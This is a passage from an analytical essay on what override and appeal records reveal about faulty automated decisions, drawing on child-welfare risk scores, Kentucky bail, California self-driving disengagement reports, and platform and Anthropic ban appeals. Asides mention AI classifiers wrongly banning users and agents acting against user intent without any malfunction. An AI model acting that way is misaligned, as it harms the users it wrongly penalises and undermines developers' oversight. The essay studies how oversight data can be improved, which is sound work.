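Their sample covered August 2016 to December 2017. They excluded reports without a score, reports the county was legally required to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports on which staff had a choice.

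The researchers therefore knew what score the software should have displayed, which is rare, but they didn't know the right decision for each child. A correctly calculated score can still predict poorly, and staff may have good reasons to depart from it.

### How often staff overrode wrong scores

Staff overrode 34% of flags overall and 43% of the flags that should not have appeared. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that people were less likely to follow the tool when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

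The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in an extended study also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, give the number of flags in a slightly smaller sample of 10,946 reports:

| | Flag displayed | Flag not displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Flag should have appeared | 891 | 1,958 |
| Flag should not have appeared | 41 | 8,056 |

Only 41 of the 932 displayed flags (about 4.4%) were wrong. Among 41 flags, the difference between overriding 34% and 43% is about four reports, which could easily be chance. Even if the difference is real, an override would be weak evidence that a flag was wrong. With the override rates from the first study, it would raise the probability only from about 4.4% to about 5.6%.

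More often, the tool failed to display a flag when it should have. It missed 1,958 of 2,849 such flags, or 69%. A log of overrides would not record these failures, just as it would not record hospital alerts that stop firing. Staff still screened in the reports with missing flags about as often as the correctly flagged ones.

The decisions were more informative when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. A decision to screen in such a report therefore roughly doubled the odds that its score was too low. The investigations also supported those decisions. Afterwards, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators couldn't see the score, so their judgement was a check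 on both the tool and the screening staff.

None of this proves that staff noticed a fault, because someone who ignored the score and read the family's file would also have screened in more of the under-scored reports. However, staff as a group did not ignore the tool. Fogliato and colleagues found that after its introduction, the share of reports screened in rose from 65% to 77% where the correct score called for a flag and fell from 61% to 49% for other reports. Staff probably used the score as one source of information among several.

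The fault also didn't affect families at random, and neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce it. When Fogliato and colleagues compared reports with the same correct score, staff were more likely to screen in those whose displayed score was too low. These families were probably at higher risk in ways that even the correct score did not capture, since a misleadingly low score is unlikely to make staff more cautious. The researchers therefore can't credit the whole difference to good judgement by staff.

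In the extended study, staff seemed more likely to screen in wrongly flagged reports than similar reports with no flag, and investigations of the wrongly flagged reports seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the study's threshold for statistical significance, but both suggest automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence that it is wrong. This doesn't contradict the first study, because a wrong flag may sway staff less than a correct one and still sway them.

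Court staff in Maryland made mistakes in calculating recommended sentences, which allowed a similar test. As Fogliato and colleagues describe it, Bushway, Owens and Piehl found in 2012 that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly too low. Override records there would have revealed the harsh errors better than the lenient ones.

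### What staff could see

Besides seeing the score, Allegheny's staff heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records in the county's data system, where the history was correct even when the tool had counted it as zero. A typical report took 30 to 60 minutes to process, which left some time to check the records. Many staff had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the records themselves.

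The fault would have been much harder to notice if staff had seen only the score, or if the same broken queries had also supplied the records on their screens. New staff who had always worked with a score might have relied on it more, though the study couldn't test this.

The tool didn't display the inputs behind a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that displaying them could have helped or harmed. Someone who knew of three earlier investigations might have noticed that the input listed zero. But staff might also have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the original records.

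Some staff already seemed to rely on the tool in this way. In a survey during the tool's first months, more than 60% said they rarely or never searched further when a score was high. Some had already done their searches, but others saw no need because the score was based on the same data. Skipping the search for that reason is reasonable when the software works, but it removes the check that could reveal a fault.

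### How the fault came to light

Nothing published suggests that override rates exposed the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues report only that it was discovered some time after the tool went into use, and the department's account does not describe the discovery. The department did explain that analysts had to spot unusual data by hand, and acknowledged that its initial quality checks were insufficient. It was later developing software to raise an alert when an input changed significantly.

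The department documented and reviewed overrides, and managers received monthly quality reports. But the tool was new, so nobody knew what a normal override rate looked like.

The rate also had other possible explanations. Over the life of the first version, staff screened out 39% of flagged reports. The department attributed this partly to the number of older children whose cases did not seem to staff like abuse or neglect, and it considered stronger measures to make decisions follow the score. It had some reason to, because hospital data confirmed that high-scoring children faced more serious injuries. But the 39% includes decisions from more than a year when the tool often displayed wrong scores.

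Staff had also complained about scores that seemed inaccurate. In the same survey, nearly three-quarters said they saw one occasionally, and another 11% said they saw one frequently. The county had only 23 screening positions in 2019, so 11% may mean two or three people. Staff who saw such scores told a supervisor, checked the data or contacted technical staff. The department has since added a way to report surprising scores in the tool, which could work like the comment box on a hospital alert.

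The department also nearly failed to notice that screeners were bypassing the score. In late 2017, staff shortages and a high volume of calls led screeners to sort reports by apparent seriousness before running the score. Some reports in the "not serious" pile waited a week or two before anyone learned that they had high-risk scores. The department had no monitoring for this and wrote that it was "lucky to catch the issue at all". It now tracks how long each report waits for a score.

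### Kentucky's bail recommendations

In Kentucky, judges' departures from a risk score reveal more about the judges than about faults in the software. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the score in use from March 2011. The score added up points for twelve yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant already had a pending case (seven points) or a prior felony conviction (one point). A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. Judges learned the category but not the exact score.

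In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. From then on, a judge who set money bail for a low-risk or moderate-risk defendant was overriding the recommendation. Before the law, 90% of cases involved low-risk or moderate-risk defendants, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail.

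Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed 119,427 cases with white defendants and 22,662 with Black defendants. Albright estimated the law's effect by comparing the change in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases. The recommendation increased the share released without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

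Even if every judge had followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because more Black defendants had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Before the law, there was little difference between Black and white defendants with the same score.

Albright found that most of the racial gap came from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges accepting the recommendation for white defendants and rejecting it for Black ones. When the analysis allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges in counties with more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often in general. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, while in a handful the figure was above 30%,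 so differences between counties could produce a large statewide gap.

Albright suggests that the judges, who are elected, thought the recommendation would protect them less from political blame in racially mixed places. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature. The data fit this explanation but can't rule out other differences between counties, or some unequal treatment by individual judges. The racial results come from the 2024 version of the paper. Albright (2025), a later version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, drops the section on them and concentrates on the overall effect of the recommendation.

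In Allegheny, human discretion may have narrowed the racial gap rather than widened it. Staff screened in 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports, a gap of nine points. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that the gap would have been fifteen points if the tool had decided alone. But they used the displayed scores, so the fault in those scores may have contributed to the fifteen-point gap. They found no sign that staff followed the tool more readily for one racial group than another.

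### Telling a faulty score from a biased response

An analyst who sees many overrides could start by recalculating a sample of scores from the original records. In Allegheny, the displayed score matched the recalculated one in only 22% of reports, although most of the errors were small. The sample has to include cases that nobody overrode, because missing flags would turn up there.

If the scores are correct, the next step is to compare the people who override them. A software fault should lead many people to override the score in the same kinds of cases, such as families with long records. In Kentucky, overrides depended heavily on which judge had the case. It is best to compare people who handle similar cases, because a city judge and a rural one may see very different defendants. Experience may also matter. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova,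 2022) examined whether how closely child-abuse hotline workers' decisions match risk scores varies with experience.

The date when a gap appears can mislead people about its cause. Kentucky's method of calculating the scores had not changed, but its racial gap opened when the recommendations began, so a chart of overrides would look as if a faulty software release had caused it.

The analyst also needs to know whether people were paying attention to the score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range. A decision that conflicts with a middling score may therefore not be a reaction to the score.

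Later outcomes can help establish whether the staff or the score was right, but investigations provide them only for the reports that staff screened in. Hospital records could fill part of this gap. In a field experiment with hundreds of social workers, *Better Together?* (2025) linked child-welfare data to hospital records across a state. Access to a risk score reduced children's hospitalisations for conditions associated with maltreatment, without changing the overall rate of investigation. The experiment measured the effect of having the score rather than the quality of individual overrides, but an analyst could use the same kind of link to see what happened to children whose reports staff had screened out.

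Overrides that correct a faulty score can also look biased when the fault mainly affects one group. A false zero changes a family's score only if it replaces a real record, and poorer families are likely to have more records with public agencies. If staff corrected those scores, their overrides would cluster among poorer families and could look like prejudice until someone recalculated the scores.

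## California's reports of drivers taking over from self-driving cars

For more than a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report how often a human took over, and it published the results. The state relied on the companies that built the cars for these records, whereas in Allegheny County the agency whose staff overrode the risk score kept the records itself. The distortions in California's records came mostly from the reporting companies, unlike in the hospitals, where they came from tired individuals who entered meaningless text.

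### What companies had to report

The industry calls a takeover a "disengagement". *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a rule in the California Code of Regulations, defined it as a deactivation of autonomous mode when the technology had detected a failure or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For a driverless car, it meant a deactivation that safety required.

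Each company filed an annual report that gave, for every disengagement, the type of road, whether a driver was present and who initiated the disengagement (the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger). The company also had to explain the cause in language a non-technical person could understand and list each vehicle's monthly mileage in autonomous mode. The reports therefore included reasons and a denominator for calculating rates, both of which are missing from Claude Code's default log. They had no field for what would have happened if the driver had done nothing.

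California's legislature authorised road tests in 2012, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued the first testing rules in 2014 (reprinted in Autoblog, 2014). In April 2018 the DMV began to allow tests without a driver and created deployment permits for companies ready to offer their cars to the public. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), 36 companies could test with a driver by June 2026, and six had received permits to test without one.

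### Which takeovers counted

A company could usually tell from its software whether the car had detected a failure, but had much more difficulty judging whether safety had required a driver to take over. A driver might take over because the car was about to hit a cyclist, because it was hesitating at a junction, or as a precaution because a fire engine was somewhere behind. The company had to decide afterwards which of these takeovers to report.

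A firm can decide which takeovers to report by simulating what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. Suppose two firms each drive 100,000 miles and have 100 takeovers. The first reports all of them, so its published rate is one per 1,000 miles. The second reports only the 5 that ended in contact with something when simulated, so its published rate is one per 20,000 miles. The second firm's cars look twenty times better, even though the two firms' cars may be equally good.

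The simulations are still useful because they offer an answer to the question the state's form left out, and the second firm's five cases may well be the ones most worth investigating. But a simulation can repeat the car's mistakes. If the sensors missed a cyclist, the reconstruction may omit the cyclist too. A regulator could check some of the other 95 cases only if the firm submitted all 100, with the 5 marked. The count of five is also small enough that chance alone could easily make it two or eight in the next 100,000 miles.

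California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed closing this gap by requiring companies to report every disengagement, whatever their simulations predicted, including those they later judged unnecessary. The document names no company that had left such disengagements out of its reports. Developers of coding agents would have the same choice if they published denial rates, since one could count every denial and another only those that its own classifier labeled justified.

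A company that expects the public to judge it by how often its drivers take over also has a reason to tell those drivers to intervene less readily. That would lower the count but make the tests more dangerous.

### Easy roads and missing cars

Companies also chose where to test. In another invented example, two firms have identical cars that need a takeover every 10,000 miles on freeways and every 500 miles on city streets. Each firm drives 100,000 miles. The firm that drives 90% of its miles on freeways has 29 takeovers, while the one that drives 90% in the city has 181, about six times as many, because it chose harder roads.

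Nobody could correct for this from the published reports, because they gave the type of road for each takeover but not the miles driven on each type. In *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025), the county's transport authority asked for miles to be broken down by road type, area and time of day.

The SFCTA found another denominator problem in the 2025 proposal. Companies applying for a permit would have reported their disengagements for the past year but their miles for the whole life of the previous permit. If a company had driven the same number of miles each year for four years, its disengagement rate would have appeared to be a quarter of the actual rate for the past year.

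Companies had to report disengagements only for cars driven under a test permit, so the records left out takeovers in cars that had moved to a deployment permit. All companies together logged just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, Waymo, which runs a commercial robotaxi service, covered 61.5 million miles from 2023 through September 2025 and had passengers on board for 32.3 million of them. The periods differ, and Waymo's total may include some test miles, but much of the driving that affected the public clearly fell outside the reporting requirement.

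A California bill, AB 3061, would have extended the reports to deployed cars from July 2025. The governor vetoed it because of concerns about the timetable, according to the SFCTA.

Even among the test miles, nearly half (4.192 million) involved no driver. Someone could still deactivate the technology remotely, but nobody was behind the wheel to act on a feeling that something was wrong. A low takeover rate on those miles could partly reflect the absence of a driver, just as a month without denials could reflect a developer having switched off the permission prompts.

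### A league table nobody was supposed to make

The state published takeovers and miles for every company, so anyone could rank the companies by the ratio of the two. The California DMV advised against this in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), its press release for the last full year of reports, which describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

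People still judged companies by their disengagement rates. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog (2026) pointed out that the self-driving company Nuro averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024. A threefold change within one company is more informative than a comparison between two, because the company may at least have used the same definition of a disengagement in both years. But Nuro was preparing to launch a robotaxi service with Uber, so it might have moved its tests to busier streets or told its drivers to be more cautious. Readers can't tell from the two averages whether the drop happened for one of these reasons or because the software got worse.

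In *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, Templeton (2021) used the reported mileage to judge how much companies were investing in tests, and concluded that Zoox had not matched Cruise and Waymo. This inference is safer than one based on the number of takeovers because it doesn't depend on what each company counted as a takeover.

Companies and their allies objected to the reports for years. In 2017 a coalition that included CEI, a free-market think tank, told the DMV that disengagement reporting had nothing to do with safe operation and was beyond the agency's authority. R Street Institute's *Skepticism of driverless car hype is warranted but shouldn't sacrifice innovation* repeats the complaint "garbage in, garbage out". Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* quotes the head of one self-driving company, who called the measure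 "woefully inadequate" for judging whether a car was ready for commercial use.

These critics had an interest in being measured less, or differently, but others shared their complaint. *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, a 2020 article by Hawkins for the technology site The Verge, cites an analyst who considered the reports "effectively meaningless" and describes the same problems with discretion in reporting and differences between the roads used for testing.

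### How California replaced the reports

In April 2025 the DMV still planned to keep the reports and make them stricter by requiring companies to file monthly instead of yearly and to use standard categories. The DMV said disengagements helped it learn what the cars had difficulty with and gave it a basis for discussing fixes with manufacturers.

By December, the California DMV had changed its position. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025) proposed reporting system failures instead of disengagements, after commenters argued that the old measure led companies to over-report routine events. SVLG, a Silicon Valley business association, thanked the department for the change.

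The new rules became final on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says the department removed the requirement to report disengagements because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The department accepted the industry's argument that drivers often take over for discretionary or operational reasons, especially during tests, and that disengagements were the available measure least directly connected with safety.

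The old rule covered only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety. The DMV's document inaccurately describes it as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. That description is closer to the DMV's own proposal of April 2025, which would have included any deactivation that a driver thought appropriate. The old rule's weakness was that it let companies decide which takeovers were needed for safety, so cautious companies could report many routine takeovers while others reported few.

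The final text, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, confirms the replacement. The section that would have covered disengagements now covers a "performance relevant system failure", meaning something has broken or deteriorated so far that the system can no longer drive reliably. A company must report every time a test driver takes over in response to such a failure, but not other takeovers. The ban on filtering by simulation remains and now applies to these failures.

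Other records cover events that takeovers could not capture:

| What companies report | Which vehicles | Main details |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Tests with a driver, and deployed vehicles | Time, exact location and cause |
| Immobilised vehicles | Driverless tests, and deployed vehicles | How long the car was stuck, how it was moved, and whether it blocked emergency services or rail tracks |
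| Hard braking | Test vehicles | What the car detected, its distance and how sharply the car slowed |
| Miles driven | Test and deployed vehicles | For tests, separate totals with and without a driver |
| Collisions | Test and deployed vehicles | The full crash report required by the federal road safety agency |
| Police notices of traffic violations | Test and deployed vehicles | The alleged violation, with its time and place |

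Companies file most of these reports monthly for test vehicles, but collisions and police notices have their own deadlines. They had to start reporting failures, immobilisations, braking and miles 120 days after the rules took effect, in late August 2026 at the earliest. It is too soon to know whether the new records work better.

### What the new records may miss

The new definition may exclude takeovers in which the software works as designed but drives unsafely. Suppose a car detects a cyclist but passes much too close because its software judges the gap acceptable. If the driver took over, the old rule applied because safety required the takeover. Under the new rule, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The list of causes includes software issues and the actions of other road users, so the DMV may expect companies to report such a case, but the wording leaves room for dispute.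 A similar definition for AI agents would omit much of what people mean by misalignment, since an agent can act against its user's intent without any software malfunction.

In its letter *Revised Proposed Amendments to the California Code of Regulations* (2025), San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA) raised similar concerns about the other measures. An immobilisation counts only if the car stops in an "active" travel lane, and the agency asked who decides which lanes are active. The final definition kept the word. The agency also warned that a car waiting half an hour for remote help might not count as unable to continue.

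Hard braking is ambiguous in the same way as a takeover. The SFMTA observed that it may mean the car responded well to a sudden danger, or that it drove carelessly and then had to stop. The rule covers only roads with speed limits of at least 35 miles per hour. The SFMTA said that almost no roads in San Francisco qualify, although more automated driving had taken place in the city than anywhere else in the state.

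Counts of immobilised cars can also reflect things other than the quality of the driving. In 2023, activists deliberately stopped some cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. But when a power cut disabled San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025, Waymo's fleet stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. No driver took over when those cars stopped, so a record of drivers' takeovers would not have included this failure, even though people across the city could see it. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the DMV had been learning about immobilised cars from social media and the news.

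The police notices are the only new record written by someone outside the company. But after a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car or gives it to the company's representative, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV. The committee could not see how the police would check that the DMV received it. A simple fix would be for officers to send the DMV a copy of every notice, as the rule already requires when they issue one without stopping the car.

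### What a single report could show

The strongest defence of the old reports is that they described individual events. In the 2019 article *California's self-driving car reports are imperfect, but they're better than nothing*, Hawkins acknowledged that the definition was vague but considered the reports the public's best view of a secretive industry.

Waymo's report for 2017 shows that a company could disclose the reasons for disengagements as well as their rate. Automotive Testing Technology International (2018) describes 63 disengagements, or one every 5,596 miles. The most common reasons were deficiencies in hardware, software and perception (the system that recognises what is around the car), rather than outside conditions such as bad weather or roadworks. An engineer could use these reasons to decide whether to fix a sensor, rewrite some code or avoid driving in the rain, but could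 not have decided this from the rate alone.

But only nine of the twenty companies that had to file that year gave specific data on why their technology failed. Like the hospitals' compulsory reason codes, the plain-language requirement didn't guarantee a useful explanation. Under the 2026 rules, companies choose from standard causes and write a description, which should make the causes easier to compare if companies apply the categories consistently.

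The reports don't appear to have led the DMV to any dangerous company. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the department had acted against only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise, in response to crashes and blocked streets. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video of the crash before the dragging. If the claims are right, the DMV could not rely on Cruise's account of even a serious crash, let alone its judgement about which takeovers were necessary.

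The Pony.ai case shows how much investigators can learn from one event. In October 2021, one of the company's test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Federal investigators found that the self-driving system had shut itself down less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. A tiny rounding error had caused a diagnostic check to falsely flag an error in the system's estimate of the car's position. The company corrected the code and recalled three vehicles.

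That shutdown fits the old definition of a disengagement, because the system had detected what it classified as a failure. An annual rate would have counted it as one event, the same as a nervous driver braking early for a fire engine. Investigators found the fault because they could establish what the software did in those seconds and why. The 2026 rules let the DMV ask for this kind of evidence, including camera footage and up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before a system failure. But the agency can only ask about failures it knows of, and it still depends on companies to report most of them.

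## Appeals against moderation decisions and account bans

California usually learned that a driver had taken control of a self-driving car only if the company testing the car reported it. When an online service removes a post or bans an account, the person affected has their own reason to object and can usually submit an appeal, so appeals could expose faulty safeguards that the company has overlooked. Some of those safeguards are AI systems. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the company detects violations of its rules with classifiers, which are versions of its Claude models set up to spot particular kinds of harm. If a classifier's mistakes get innocent people banned, a deployed AI system is acting against its developer's intent.

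### From an automated decision to a reversal

Software usually makes the first moderation decision. Drecksler (2026) writes in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, and that no person reviewed 94.1% of those removals. The service then notifies the user, who can appeal. A reviewer either upholds the decision or reverses it by restoring the post or account. In the EU, a user who still disagrees can go to an independent dispute body or to court.

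Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a case that a TikTok user in Romania brought to the centre, one of these bodies, in March 2025, after TikTok suspended their account for hate speech. The centre asked TikTok for the post behind the suspension, received it in May and found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok followed the centre's recommendation to restore the post and remove the "strike", a mark that counts towards a ban.

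### What the Digital Services Act puts on record

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) governs much of this process. When a service removes or restricts content, it must send the user a "statement of reasons" that names the law or rule the user allegedly broke. Platforms also upload these statements to a public database, which the European Commission has run since September 2023. Anyone can search and download the anonymised entries, according to the Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

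The DSA also requires platforms to let users appeal by complaining to the platform itself. Users must have at least six months to complain, and platforms must handle complaints diligently and without discrimination, according to the text of the law reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Virkkunen writes in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* that platforms should have qualified staff to keep the decisions fair.

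The dispute bodies' decisions aren't binding, but platforms must engage with them in good faith. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) lists what platforms must publish about these disputes: how many users filed, how the disputes ended, how long they typically took and how often the platform carried out the decision. Since February 2026, the largest platforms have published all their moderation figures in a common format.

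The statements of reasons are the least useful of these records for finding mistakes. They contain the platform's own account of why it acted, so a wrongful removal looks just like a correct one. Complaint outcomes are more informative because someone has reviewed the case a second time.

### Reversal rates on large platforms

In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The average hides large differences. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the platforms' reports for July to December 2025:

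| Service | Complaints | Reversed, fully or partly | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% | 7.1 million |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% | 673,000 |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% | 287,000 |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% | 15,400 |

A platform's reversal rate depends on how many baseless complaints it receives, so the difference in rates does not show that TikTok makes almost five times as many mistakes as YouTube. YouTube reported 1,516,915 suspensions of users for repeatedly filing baseless complaints, nearly all such suspensions on the largest platforms. If half of YouTube's complaints were baseless, the reversal rate among the rest would be about 19%.

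A reversal may also have causes other than a mistake. An Amazon seller might get a listing back by supplying a missing document, even though the company was right to remove it at the time. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints but published no outcomes, so nobody outside the company can calculate a reversal rate.

The DSA requires platforms to report the error rate of their automated moderation, but platforms measure it in very different ways. For September 2023, TikTok reported an error rate of about 6%, based on the proportion of videos and ads that it reinstated after an appeal. Its next report, for October to December 2023, gave a rate of 1.4%, but the drop doesn't show that the software improved, because TikTok had switched to the proportion of automated decisions that were overturned and included more types of decision.

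In those same three months, TikTok received 1,588,819 appeals from people whose content it had removed or restricted, and it reversed 945,095 restrictions, or roughly 59 for every 100 appeals. TikTok warns against comparing these figures directly because some appeals and decisions fall in different periods. The error rate can be 1.4% while the reversal rate is near 59% if TikTok counts every unchallenged decision as correct, as it appears to do under its definition.

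In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, a former trust and safety data scientist at the design company Canva, calls the accuracy figures published under this requirement "essentially meaningless". Davy argues that platforms should publish precision, the share of blocked content that actually broke the rules. A platform can only calculate precision by having people judge a sample of its decisions, including decisions nobody appealed.

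### Disputes won by default

Outside reviewers have no stake in the first decision, but the rate at which they overturn decisions can still be hard to interpret. Maynard reports that dispute bodies decided 7,770 cases brought against the largest platforms in the second half of 2025 and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them. Maynard suggests that the strongest cases may be the ones that reach these bodies, or that platforms may be too quick to uphold their own decisions on review.

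A third explanation is that many of these rulings had nothing to do with the content. If a platform doesn't hand over the disputed post, the body may find for the user by default. Appeals Centre Europe made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, and 7,378 of them were defaults. Platforms lost 88% of all decisions, compared with 59% of the 2,907 in which the centre saw the content.

Account suspensions are the closest match to bans from an AI service, but the evidence on them is especially limited. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but obtained the content in fewer than 150. It overturned 35% of those suspensions. Platforms decided which cases the centre could examine, so the rate may be different for the rest.

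Winning a dispute doesn't guarantee that the platform changes its decision. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok eventually handled content as the dispute body User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, but Meta's platforms did so in only about 13%. An analyst who counted only restored accounts would miss many decisions that an independent reviewer had judged wrong.

### Anthropic's bans

Anthropic publishes global totals for its own bans and appeals every six months. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, while Anthropic banned 11.4 million between January and June 2026. The company's published series starts in the second half of 2024:

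| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate | Overturned as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

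Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both grew almost eightfold. Overturned bans grew faster, about 25-fold, because a larger share of appeals succeeded.

Davy describes a similar pattern at Meta. In late 2024 the company's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy infers that Meta was wrongly blocking at least somewhat more content. The same inference is reasonable for Anthropic, since it reversed 40,300 more bans in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. It is much harder to tell whether a larger share of its bans was wrong.

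### Why the overturn rate tripled

Anthropic seems to have tightened its enforcement in 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) cites a share filing in which Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Stricter classifiers would catch more borderline accounts, and probably more innocent ones.

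The mix of bans may also have changed. Anthropic can ban people for misusing Claude, creating an account from an unsupported country, or breaking the terms of service. A mistake about somebody's location might be much easier to disprove than an accusation of misuse. In an invented example, 2% of appeals against misuse bans succeed and 20% of appeals against location bans do. If location bans grow from 7% of appeals to 48%, the overall overturn rate rises from 3.3% to 10.6%, even though neither type of ban has become less accurate.

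Identity checks are another possible source of easily corrected bans. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), a post on a personal blog, says that Anthropic had been testing checks since April 2026 on a limited sample of accounts it suspected of abuse or underage use. An adult mistaken for a child could then prove their age. But a limited test over less than three months seems unlikely to explain most of the 42,000 reversals.

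Slow decisions could also produce the jump. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 42,000 reversals came from the 398,000 appeals filed in the same period, and it warns on its help page that responses are taking longer than normal. If Anthropic decided only a third of its late-2025 appeals by the end of December and the rest by June, a constant success rate of about 9.7% would produce both periods' figures. This explanation seems unlikely, though, because the overturn rate was also low in the two half-years before that, so Anthropic would have had to fall behind for a long time.

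The latest jump in bans does not reflect a change in Anthropic's stated definition, because the 2026 report uses the same wording as the previous one. Comparisons with earlier periods are less secure. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic described its bans as responses to violations of its usage policy, and the next report added violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions.

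Anthropic could distinguish these explanations with data it probably already has:

| Possible cause | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Classifiers or rules became less accurate | The same reviewers judge random bans from both periods |
| The mix of bans changed | Bans, appeals and reversals for each reason |
| Reviewers became more lenient or received better evidence | Reviewers judge a sample of 2025 appeals again under the 2026 procedure |
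| Decisions came late | Outcomes grouped by the month of the ban |
| Different people appealed | Appeal rates by country, type of account and reason for the ban |

Breaking down the overturn rate by reason would be the easiest place to start, because it needs no new reviews. If the rate rose sharply for only one of those reasons, the company would also know which classifier or rule to examine.

### How many bans were wrong

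The 10.6% overturn rate covers only the 398,000 people who appealed, so it gives little evidence of how often decisions about the other 11 million accounts were wrong. It may understate the error rate even among people who appealed, because reviewers can repeat the first mistake. A reviewer who sees the same excerpt as the classifier, with the classifier's verdict attached, may easily agree with it.

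The published figures give a lower bound on the number of wrongful bans. If every reversal corrected a wrongful ban, at least 42,000 of the 11.4 million bans (0.37%) were wrong, compared with at least 1,700 of 1.45 million (0.12%) in the previous half-year. These bounds are approximate because some reversals may apply to bans from an earlier period, and reviewers sometimes restore accounts that deserved their bans.

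The true number depends on two unknown shares. Let R be the number of reversals, a the share of wrongly banned users who appeal and s the share of those appeals that reviewers grant. Then:

Wrongful bans = R ÷ (a × s)

The lower bound assumes that every wrongly banned user appealed and reviewers granted all of those appeals, so that a and s are both 100%. If 20% of wrongly banned users appealed and reviewers granted 70% of their appeals, there were 300,000 wrongful bans, or 2.6% of the total. If only 5% appealed and reviewers granted half of their appeals, there were 1.68 million, or 14.7%. Both results are consistent with Anthropic's published numbers, so the company can't determine from the overturn rate alone whether its classifiers are excellent or bad.

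Facebook has known about this problem since at least 2019. According to Davy, an expert group it had commissioned recommended publishing reversal rates, but not as the only public measure of accuracy. The group also asked Facebook to publish precision, which the company already measured internally. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate precision figures and, according to Davy, still hasn't published them.

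### Auditing bans that nobody appealed

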